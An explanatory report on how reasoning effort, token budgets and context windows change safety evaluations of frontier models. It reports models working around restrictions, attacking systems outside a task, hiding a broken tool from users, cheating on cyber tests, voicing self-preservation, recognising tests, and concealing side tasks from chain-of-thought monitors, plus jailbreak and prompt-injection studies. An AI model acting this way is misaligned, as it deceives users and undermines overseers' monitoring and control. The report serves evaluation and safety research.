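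Testing at the setting most people use is a sensible way to estimate everyday harm. It is less suited to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon would probably choose maximum effort. OpenAI measured Sol's abilities at maximum effort and its refusals at the lowest, so neither result shows how often Sol refuses when it is most capable. OpenAI's filters add a second layer of protection.

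A month later, OpenAI used maximum effort for many of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. These tests check whether a model respects restrictions and is honest with its users. OpenAI doesn't state an effort setting in its text on refusals and jailbreaks, but it breaks down some other results by effort or reasoning length, including how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. Astra also has a setting called Ultra, which OpenAI used with up to 64 subagents in a hacking test. OpenAI doesn't say whether the "maximum" in its alignment tests includes Ultra.

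Anthropic's models have had an effort setting since at least Claude Opus 4.5, whose system card has a section on the "effort" parameter. Claude Opus 5 has five reasoning levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The highest level does not always give the best results. Claude Fable 5 did best at high effort, not maximum, on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 beat other leading models on a difficult coding test even at medium effort.

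Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. If the models reasoned for different lengths of time in these tests, some of the difference could come from effort.

Effort is also distinct from speed, which developers sell separately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Faster generation is not in itself a reason to expect the model's refusals to change.

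### Refusals and resistance to attack

Extra effort could plausibly make refusals more reliable, because a model that can reason for longer has more opportunity to detect that a request is a trick. OpenAI writes that reasoning allows its models to follow specific guidelines and better resist attempts to bypass safety rules.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya, Barak and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how much the models reasoned. One of several kinds of attack was to plant instructions in web pages that the model had to read. More reasoning usually made the attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, even though the researchers had not trained the models to resist the attacks.

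The exceptions included harmful requests where it is debatable what the rules allow. This limitation is important in biology, where the same laboratory advice can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but when a rule is ambiguous, it does not settle what the rule allows and may lead the model to find a justification for answering.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also helped smaller open models resist attacks, as long as the attacker saw only the final answer. When the attacker could read the reasoning too, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because harmful material could appear at any step. For example, if each thousand tokens of reasoning has an independent 1% chance of containing something harmful, a chain of 16,000 tokens has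 about a 15% chance of containing it somewhere. This matters less for OpenAI's models, whose raw chain of thought users cannot see, than for open models that anyone can run.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and training has since changed how well models resist attacks. OpenAI reports that on one fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. The prompts were built to defeat earlier models, so Sol's low score is not typical of its behaviour in normal use. But because two models can differ by more than 90 points on the same prompts, comparing releases is a poor way to measure the effect of effort. A useful experiment has to keep the model fixed and change only the effort setting.

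OpenAI could partly measure how effort settings affect safety behaviour with tests it already runs. In the biology know-how test, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% counting refusals as correct, a difference of 16 questions. If OpenAI published that difference for each effort setting, readers could see whether Astra refuses less often when it reasons for longer. A drop in refusals would be especially dangerous in biology.

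### Honesty and respect for limits

Maximum effort does not by itself make a model honest or careful. OpenAI compared Sol and Astra at maximum effort, without the safeguards it uses in its products and on cases chosen to be difficult:

| Test at maximum effort | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Looking for a way around a restriction | 64% | 19% |
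| Planted target in hacking exercises | Attacking a system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Broken search tool, revised version | Not telling the user that search was unavailable | 77.8% | 1.6% |

Sol failed in most runs of all three tests, even at its highest reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout its training. The comparison does not show whether Sol would have done better or worse at a lower setting.

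An earlier experiment suggested that more reasoning could make conduct worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele, Chen and colleagues (2025), a group that included Anthropic researchers, built tasks on which models did worse as they reasoned for longer. Most measured accuracy, for example on simple counting problems with irrelevant details added. Others asked models about risks from advanced AI, and Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation when it reasoned for longer about these questions. Its answers are weak evidence about what a model would do with real tools.

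OpenAI's tests for its dots agents come closer to measuring conduct. OpenAI gave Astra simulated deadlines from four minutes to one year, with a clock it could check and a way to wait, and reran its alignment tests. A longer deadline is not the same as a higher effort setting, but both allow the model to do more before it finishes. The failure rates hardly changed:

| Failure rate for Astra | Maximum reasoning | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year |
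|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working around a warning | 17.4% | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Not admitting that search was broken | 1.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The 17.4% and the 19% in the previous table come from slightly different versions of the warnings test at the same setting. Revising the test therefore changed the score about as much as extending the deadline from four minutes to four hours. The one-year result is the hardest to interpret, because Astra spent less simulated time on the tasks at that setting and may have been less engaged with them.

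Astra's failure rate for the broken search tool was lower with maximum reasoning than with any deadline. This might mean that reasoning helps a model admit a problem, but the setups differ in other ways and the gap is at most 1.7 percentage points. A comparison of low and maximum effort with everything else unchanged would be more informative. OpenAI tested a range of reasoning budgets where it considered them relevant, but for these two tests it gives a number in the text only for the maximum.

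In another test, OpenAI changed Astra's permissions while it was working, for example by withdrawing its authority to take an action. The dots version passed 45 of 49 episodes, or 91.8%. With explicit reasoning budgets, Astra passed between 92.2% and 93.3%, with no clear trend as the budget rose. One episode in 49 is about two percentage points, so the differences are too small to count as an improvement.

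The number of tasks made more difference than the deadline. OpenAI gave the dots version a series of related tasks and measured the share of runs with a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. That share was 8.6% with five tasks between the first and last, and 19.7% with ten. If each group of five tasks carried an independent 8.6% risk, ten would produce a rate of about 16%, so most of the increase may reflect more opportunities for a violation. Explicit reasoning budgets made little difference in the shorter series but improved results in the longer one. Extra reasoning may help a model keep track of its limits over a long job, but longer jobs also add risk.

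Factual accuracy also seems to depend on effort. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer mistakes than Sol on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models, and that its advantage was greatest at very low reasoning settings. Effort must therefore change the error rate of at least one of the two models. Most likely, Sol makes fewer mistakes at higher effort.

A higher setting can also make tests less reliable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated a near-final version of Astra for OpenAI. In 41.1% of samples at "xhigh", the second-highest of Apollo's settings, Astra's reasoning expressed awareness that it was in a test. At "max", the rate was 50.6%. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a suspicion, so some of the increase may be because Astra mentioned its suspicions more often, not because it noticed more tests. Either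 way, a model that behaves well after recognising a test may behave differently elsewhere. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

### Longer reasoning and monitoring

Developers can read a model's chain of thought to look for signs of misconduct that its actions don't reveal. For instance, a model that deliberately does poor work may produce the same result as one that made an honest mistake. Monitorability is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out from such evidence what the first model did or why.

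OpenAI measures monitorability with tests from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Some tests add a hint to a question, and the monitor has to determine whether the hint changed the model's answer. Others use problems with few valid solution paths, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether a coding model cheated.

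The score is roughly the rate at which the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present, multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work would score about 0.72. One that flagged all work as cheating would catch every case but score zero, because it would clear no honest work.

Monitorability generally improves as models write longer chains of thought. OpenAI reported this pattern for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, and found GPT-5.5 about as easy to monitor as earlier GPT-5 reasoning models. It found the same pattern in tests of Astra, with Sol as the monitor. This is the best-supported effect of longer reasoning on a safety property, because OpenAI has found it with several models and two monitors.

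However, OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol at most reasoning lengths. The gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer, and most of it came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty chains more often. In two sets of tests, on destructive actions and health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. On the health questions, information added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

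The same effort setting can produce different amounts of visible reasoning in different models. At medium effort, Astra wrote much shorter chains of thought than Sol and was harder to monitor in almost every test. A monitoring result from one model's medium setting may therefore not hold for the next model's.

One reason may be that Astra needs less written reasoning to begin with. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models for OpenAI, measuring the difficulty of mathematics problems each could solve half the time without writing out any reasoning. It expressed difficulty as a length of time, which was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra's figure might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

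Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI gave the models harmless instructions about their chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. In chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Control becomes harder as chains get longer, which is another reason longer reasoning is easier to trust.

The pattern was similar when OpenAI told Astra to carry out a forbidden side task in secret. Monitors that read only the chain of thought missed the task more often at lower effort. In one of these tests, Astra was more likely to mention the task in its reasoning at higher effort. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did much better. One designed for the test caught almost every case, but the monitor OpenAI uses in practice did not always give such cases its highest priority.

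Higher effort did not always lead to more visible reasoning. In one test, Astra wrote much less when it had information about a monitor, and some runs at the highest effort settings contained no chain of thought at all. A monitor with access to the actions still caught all of these cases. For a model like Astra, raising the effort setting does not remove the need to monitor its actions.

### Which setting is the worst case?

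The evidence supports different conclusions for different properties:

| Property | Likely effect of more effort | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting clear-cut attacks | Improves if the reasoning is hidden | Moderate for 2025 models, weak for current ones |
| Refusing requests in grey areas | Unclear | Weak |
| Factual accuracy | Probably improves | Weak, inferred from a comparison of two models |
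| Respecting restrictions | Little change | Moderate for Astra, mostly from tests of longer deadlines |
| Admitting failure | Little change, or a slight improvement | Weak |
| Monitorability of the chain of thought | Improves, with exceptions | Fairly strong, but levels differ between models |
| Voicing awareness of a test | Increases | Weak, from two settings of one model |

The worst-case effort setting depends on what is being evaluated. Monitoring the chain of thought is usually hardest at low effort, where models write the least. Refusals matter most at high effort if that is where the model is most capable. A model may also be more likely to recognise a test at high effort. OpenAI chose the lowest setting to evaluate Sol's safety behaviour and the maximum to evaluate Astra's alignment. Both choices are defensible, but neither covers the whole range.

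Many of these tests are automated, so running them at both ends of the range would cost far less than repeating a study with human experts. A middle setting is worth adding when results at the two ends differ, or when a score might peak partway, as Fable 5's did on the vending-machine test. Developers should also report how many reasoning tokens the model wrote at each setting, so that readers can tell whether "medium" or "maximum" still means the same amount of reasoning as it did for the previous model.

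## Cyber tests whose results keep rising with the token budget

A tester has to choose a token budget for an AI agent as well as an effort setting. A hard hacking task can take hundreds of steps, so a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has the best evidence on how much this matters. When it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model's results were still improving at the largest budgets AISI allowed.

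### GPT-5.5 at the limits

OpenAI gave AISI two versions of GPT-5.5 before launch. One was representative of the product, and the other refused fewer hacking requests. OpenAI published the test results in its system card.

AISI's narrow tasks test individual hacking skills in self-contained setups, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. With five attempts per task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were between 13 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

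AISI also uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. One, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never did. GPT-5.5 could not complete a second network, which simulates an industrial control system.

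AISI judged that GPT-5.5 may be able to carry out a whole attack on a small, poorly secured company network once it has a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and leaves out many security tools that real companies use, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on better-protected networks.

One success in ten attempts is also an imprecise measurement, with a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 0.3% to 45%. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three successes in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 on the same network. Chance could explain the difference. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts 38% of the time, and at least three times 32% of the time.

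The May post also covered a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial network in three of ten. No model had completed the industrial network before. AISI again used up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep improving with more, especially for recent models.

### The same model with more tokens

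A comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mixes the effects of a better model and a larger budget. To isolate the effect of the budget, AISI has run the same models for longer and recorded how many tokens they had used when they succeeded. It published the first of these studies, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, with the security firm Irregular in March 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covered more models in June. AISI's *More compute, more capability* then estimated how budgets affect the length of task that models can complete.

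| Test | Models | Token budget per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks, March study | Released before and during November 2025 | Raised from 10 million to 50 million | About 8% of tasks solved only with the larger budget |
| 71 capture-the-flag tasks, June study | Ten, from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview | Up to 50 million | All ten still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones, June study | Five, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | Up to 100 million | Three still improving at the limit |
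| Narrow tasks, length completed with 80% reliability | Best recent models | Raised from 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours of expert work to 14 |

In the March study, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each equal gain required twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones.

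All ten models counted as still improving, but the threshold was low. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain between half the token budget and the full budget, and counted a model as still improving if that gain implied at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Each model made five attempts at each of the 71 tasks, or 355 in all, so two successes in the second half of the budget were enough to meet the threshold. No model had stopped improving completely, but some may have had little left to gain.

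On The Last Ones, the two models whose scores levelled off probably did so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore come from a weak model or a very strong one, and evaluators need the score to tell which.

The estimate of 14 hours is rough because it exceeds the length of the longest narrow task, which takes an expert 12 hours. The rise with token budget is clearer. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of budgets.

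Tests with small token budgets underestimate models' ability, especially on long tasks. Across AISI's hacking tasks and a set of software tasks from the research non-profit METR, a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 20 million would have concluded that none of them could do it. Even on the narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 solved only five of the six longest every time with 2.5 million tokens, but solved the sixth every time too without a limit.

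Some of the late successes may reflect cheating rather than hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run could give a model more chances to find a shortcut in the test, so testers need to read the runs that succeed late before counting them as evidence of skill.

The gains also vary widely outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics problems, but raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points on a set of medical questions. According to AISI, the gains differ because extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work. Laboratory advice is hard to check, so the case for very large token budgets is weaker in biology.

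A test of a parallel mode does not replace a test of a longer run either. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget, but did not include the hacking tasks. Splitting the budget added 28 points on the medical questions but only about three on the mathematics problems and on a set of software tasks that take many steps with tools. Hacking is more like the software tasks, which may be why Google found no advantage for Deep Think in hacking. A developer looking for the upper end of a model's hacking ability should probably start with longer runs.

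### A result that comes with a budget

AISI illustrates the problem for safety thresholds with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the alert threshold were 40%, a developer that tested only at 2 million tokens would think the model was far below it. At 50 million, the gap would be 10 points, and if the trend continued, the model would reach the threshold at about 180 million.

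The developer could still truthfully report that the model stayed below 40% with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, but it would need further evidence to leave out the token limit. A claim that a model is below a threshold holds only up to the budget tested, and a still-rising curve is a specific reason to doubt that it holds much further.

The trend might not continue. A model can run into tasks it cannot solve at any token budget, and a success rate cannot rise above 100%. AISI is working on ways to use small-budget runs to forecast the results of large-budget ones. It is also trying to identify the smallest budget at which a result becomes informative, by checking whether a model has stopped reaching new tasks. Until such forecasts have proved reliable, it is safer to extend the claim by running at least some of the hardest tasks for longer.

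Cost is not yet a strong reason to stop at AISI's limits. In the March study, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, an attempt with a limit of 180 million would cost at most about $220. The expense for testers comes from running many tasks several times each, which an attacker with one target does not have to do.

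Irregular suggests choosing a token budget based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 10% succeed, each success costs $100. This figure usually falls as the budget rises, because more attempts have time to finish, then rises again as the model spends tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is an efficient place to test, but it can be too low for a safety threshold, because a government or a criminal group may be willing to pay well above that cost for a valuable target.

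### OpenAI's search for flaws in real software

OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity. AISI's rising curves could not show whether it was Critical, because AISI's networks have no active defenders. To be Critical, a model must be able to find and build working attacks on many well-defended, real-world systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

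OpenAI relied more on VulnLMP, its multi-day search for flaws in widely used software, to rule out Critical. The larger budget clearly helped GPT-5.5, which kept research campaigns going for days, reproduced the faults it found and explained their causes. Supervision redirected the campaigns over time, so these achievements were not entirely the model's own.

GPT-5.5 still never produced a complete attack. It misjudged which leads to develop and had trouble discarding faults that were harmless or could only stop a program from working.

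OpenAI gives no token count or budget curve for VulnLMP, so we can't tell how much a longer run would have added. It would probably have added little if GPT-5.5 made most of its progress on the first day, but if the model was still gaining partial control of new programs on the last day, the case against rating it Critical would be weaker. OpenAI could have reported how many faults reached each stage of exploit development at several token budgets, which would have shown whether the model was getting closer to a complete attack even though it never produced one.

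OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical five months later. Astra was a new model, so its classification does not show that GPT-5.5 would have reached Critical with more tokens.

### What falling prices do to an old result

A test result that only a government would pay for today may soon be affordable for a small criminal group. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that takes a $10,000 run today would cost about $770 in a year and about $59 in two years.

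Suppose a developer limits its tests to $10,000 per attempt because it thinks few attackers would spend more. A year later, an attacker with $10,000 could buy performance that would have cost $130,000 at the time of the test, a level the developer never measured.

Most of the 13-fold fall in the cost of reaching the same score must come from newer models, because existing models usually get cheaper slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that listed prices for the same model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, with exceptions such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of o3. A test of what $10,000 spent on GPT-5.5 can do therefore stays fairly current, but the assumption that attacks at that level will remain too expensive for most people goes out of date much faster.

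The cheaper model may also come from a different developer with weaker safeguards. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer that assigns a lower risk rating partly because an attack would be expensive should therefore date that judgement and revisit it, even if its own model has not changed.

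Estimates of the fall in price differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also looked at the cost of a given benchmark score and found a fall of five- to tenfold a year. Here is what each estimate would do to a $10,000 run:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | About $770 |
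| Roodman and Bye, soon after a model first reaches a score | 75-fold | About $130 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after that | 4.7-fold | About $2,100 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | $1,000 to $2,000 |
| Zhu, adjusted for model quality | About 2-fold | About $4,800 |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | About $10,000 |

The last row reflects a change in how models work. Zhu found that reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell, so the price of a finished task stopped falling. Roodman and Bye instead looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score at each date. Their method is closer to the situation of an attacker who wants to repeat something an older model could do, because the attacker can choose the cheapest model that is good enough.

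### From exam scores to attacks

The 13-fold estimate comes from five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and none of them measures hacking. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. Roodman and Bye warn that their figures should not be taken as exact, and the rate of decline for cyberattacks could fall outside both ranges.

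There is some direct evidence on the cost of hacking, but not enough to calculate a yearly rate of change. Irregular tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI on 11 long attack scenarios and found that the average cost per success was 2.7 times lower than for GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier. The average success rate rose nearly threefold, from 9% to 26%. The saving therefore seems to have come almost entirely from fewer failed attempts, with little change in the cost of each attempt.

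More recently, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, at about $1,000 each. The task was different from VulnLMP, so GLM 5.3 did not necessarily succeed where GPT-5.5 had failed. Epoch AI could repeat the test with new models every few months to estimate how quickly attacks get cheaper. That estimate would be much better than one based on any set of mathematics problems.

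Even an accurate estimate of how fast AI costs fall would apply to only part of the cost of an attack, because attackers may also have to pay for skilled people, servers and stolen access. If AI accounts for $4,000 of a $10,000 attack and the other costs stay the same, a 13-fold fall in the AI cost reduces the total to about $6,300. The saving would be larger if AI also replaced some of the skilled people.

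Falling token prices also matter less for attacks that a model cannot complete at any budget. If OpenAI was right that poor judgement limited GPT-5.5 in VulnLMP, cheaper tokens alone would not have enabled it to produce a complete attack.

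## Longer context windows on existing models

The context window, which is separate from the token budget, limits how much text a model can take into account at once. Developers can raise this limit after a model is released. In August 2025, Anthropic extended the window of Claude Sonnet 4, which had been out since May, from 200,000 tokens to one million. Anthropic appears to have published no new safety assessment of the change.

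### What changed in Claude Sonnet 4

According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025), the new window holds more than 75,000 lines of code or dozens of research papers. The extension began as a public beta for large API customers, who turned it on by adding a header to their requests, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains. Input tokens cost twice as much in prompts over 200,000 tokens, so filling the new window cost $6, compared with 60 cents for the old one.

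The weights probably stayed the same, although Anthropic's announcement does not mention them. The model kept its name, and customers could choose the longer window for each request. The older Claude 3 models could also read more than Anthropic let most customers send. *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's March 2024 statement that all three could accept over a million tokens, although they launched with a limit of 200,000.

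*Anthropic's Claude AI model can now handle longer prompts* reports that Anthropic's researchers had worked on the "effective context window", meaning how much of a long prompt the model can understand, and that the company would not explain its techniques. This leaves some doubt, because the techniques may have included extra training before or after the May release.

A bug that summer showed that the longer window could also affect answers to ordinary requests. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for the coming million-token window, and users got worse answers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) adds that about 30% of people using Claude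 Code, its coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations had missed the decline. The two configurations did not perform equally well, whether or not their weights were identical, and a developer that relied on shared weights as evidence of equal performance would have had no reason to check.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic has revised the Claude 4 system card twice since May 2025. In July it added a footnote and fixed some formatting, and in September it corrected the figures for one coding test. Neither changelog entry concerns the longer window, but Anthropic may have run tests that it did not publish.

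Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers another release from that month, Claude Opus 4.1, which the company describes as an incremental improvement on Opus 4. Anthropic's policy did not require new threshold tests for such a small step, but the company voluntarily ran automated ones, along with shorter checks of refusals and alignment. It published no assessment of the fivefold increase in input length, which it released under an existing model name rather than a new one.

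The May tests of Sonnet 4 are weak evidence of how it behaves with very long inputs. Anthropic's main refusal test used simple prompts with one response each, and 98.99% of Sonnet 4's responses were harmless. In longer tests, Anthropic found that long conversations, or ones presented as research or education, sometimes led all its models to give answers that were not clearly harmless. That was a reason to repeat some refusal tests before letting customers send five times as much text.

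The case for repeating the threshold tests was weaker. Anthropic had released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 but Sonnet 4 under Level 2, which has lighter safeguards, because Sonnet 4's dangerous abilities had not improved enough to need Level 3. With the longer window, Sonnet 4 would have needed Level 3 only if the window made it considerably more capable at the relevant tasks.

### Reading more and thinking longer

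Extra reasoning gives a model more computation to use on the information it has, while a longer context window lets it take in more information. Suppose a security flaw arises from how two distant parts of a program interact. A model that can see only one part may reason for hours without finding the flaw, but might find it quickly if it could see both.

Customers describe this advantage in Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of a similar extension, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. One customer runs an agent that reviews software changes. Large changes did not fit into 200,000 tokens, so the agent had to read them in pieces and lost track of connections between files. Anthropic chose the testimonials, but the problem is real, and someone searching a large program for flaws to exploit would face it too.

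An agent can already work beyond its context window through compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the record with a summary. This lets a run continue for millions of tokens but loses detail. A longer window postpones the first compaction.

How much a longer context window improves results depends on how often tasks fill the old one. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) ran a coding agent with windows of 20,480, 43,008 and 262,144 tokens. Fewer than 1% of tasks filled the largest window, so a million-token window would have made almost no difference.

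Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to Sonnet 4, support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that the model scored 77.2% on 500 real software problems with a 200,000-token window and 78.2% with a million-token window, a gain of five problems. Running several attempts in parallel and choosing among them raised the score to 82.0%, a gain almost five times as large. However, these problems probably seldom need a very long window, so the results don't measure how much one helps on tasks that do.

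A developer can check its existing test records to see whether a longer window calls for new capability tests. If hardly any runs came near the old limit, the scores on those tasks should still hold. The developer would need to repeat the runs that did reach the limit and add tasks that the old window made impractical, such as looking for flaws across an entire codebase.

### Ability and refusals up to 200,000 tokens

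Very long inputs can weaken refusals. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how refusals and ability changed in four models as inputs grew longer. They used AgentHarm, a set of 44 tasks in areas such as fraud and disinformation that require an agent to use several simulated tools. They gave the agent step-by-step instructions to keep the tasks easy, then added filler text, up to 200,000 tokens in most tests. They also ran harmless tasks to see whether the agent could still do the work.

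| Model | Advertised window | Score on harmless tasks as input grew | Refusal rate on harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Stayed very high |

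The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects a discrepancy in the paper. The abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the main text puts it at half the original 80%.

A fall in refusals is dangerous only if the model can still carry out the request. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to refusing less while staying capable, with somewhat higher scores on harmful tasks over part of the range of context lengths.

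Higher refusal rates are not necessarily an improvement either. GPT-4.1-nano also got worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They found that a small share of refusals came only after the agent had begun the task, when it might already have done some harm.

The effect did not grow steadily with length. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often at 200,000 tokens than with no filler, then less often at 800,000. A developer that tests only a short prompt and a full window could therefore miss the length in between where the model performs worst.

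The study has only 44 tasks, so a change of 10 points amounts to about four tasks. Its models are also more than a year old, and GPT-5, the strongest of them, refused throughout. Newer models seem safer over long runs. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools over many steps, GPT-5.6 Sol completed unsafe tasks 2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 4% of the time. Unsafe behaviour often appeared only after several steps that looked safe, so a test of the first response would have missed much of it.

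Repeating the runs also exposed more failures, with Sol's failure rate rising from 3% for a single run to 8% when any failure in five runs counted. If every scenario had the same 3% risk on each run, independent of the other runs, the five-run rate would be about 14%, so Sol's failures were probably concentrated in a few scenarios. That makes them easier to study if the tester runs each scenario more than once. However, *BLINDSPOT* measures the effect of many steps, and a run can have many steps without coming near a million tokens.

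### When agents lose track of instructions

Long inputs can cause trouble even when the user has no harmful intent. A user may tell an agent never to delete certain files, and the agent may work on several other tasks before that instruction matters. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested this with 412 cases in six areas of tool use. All seven models sometimes resumed a task without respecting an earlier safety constraint, and the failure rate for GPT-5.5 reached 11.5%. The failures seen in GPT-5.5 disappeared with a safeguard that restored the constraints and checked each action before the agent carried it out.

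A longer window might help here, because compaction can remove the instruction altogether. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied how summaries drop such constraints. If the whole record fits in the window, the model can still read the original instruction, but it may not act on it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, describes web agents whose success rate dropped from 40–50% to below 10% when researchers placed the same task in a longer history, even though the information the agents needed was still in the window. The agents failed mostly because they lost track of the original goal and repeated unproductive steps.

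Outside researchers will struggle to test all this at full length. *Lost in Context Compaction* reports that one experiment at 220,000 tokens cost about $800 with GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and that testing the leading models at a million tokens was too expensive. A developer can afford a basic check, though. At Sonnet 4's launch price, the input for 200 harmful requests that each filled the million-token window would have cost about $1,200. If the share of harmless responses had fallen from 99% to 90%, the number of harmful ones would have risen from about two to 20, which is easy to notice.

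### Advertised and usable length

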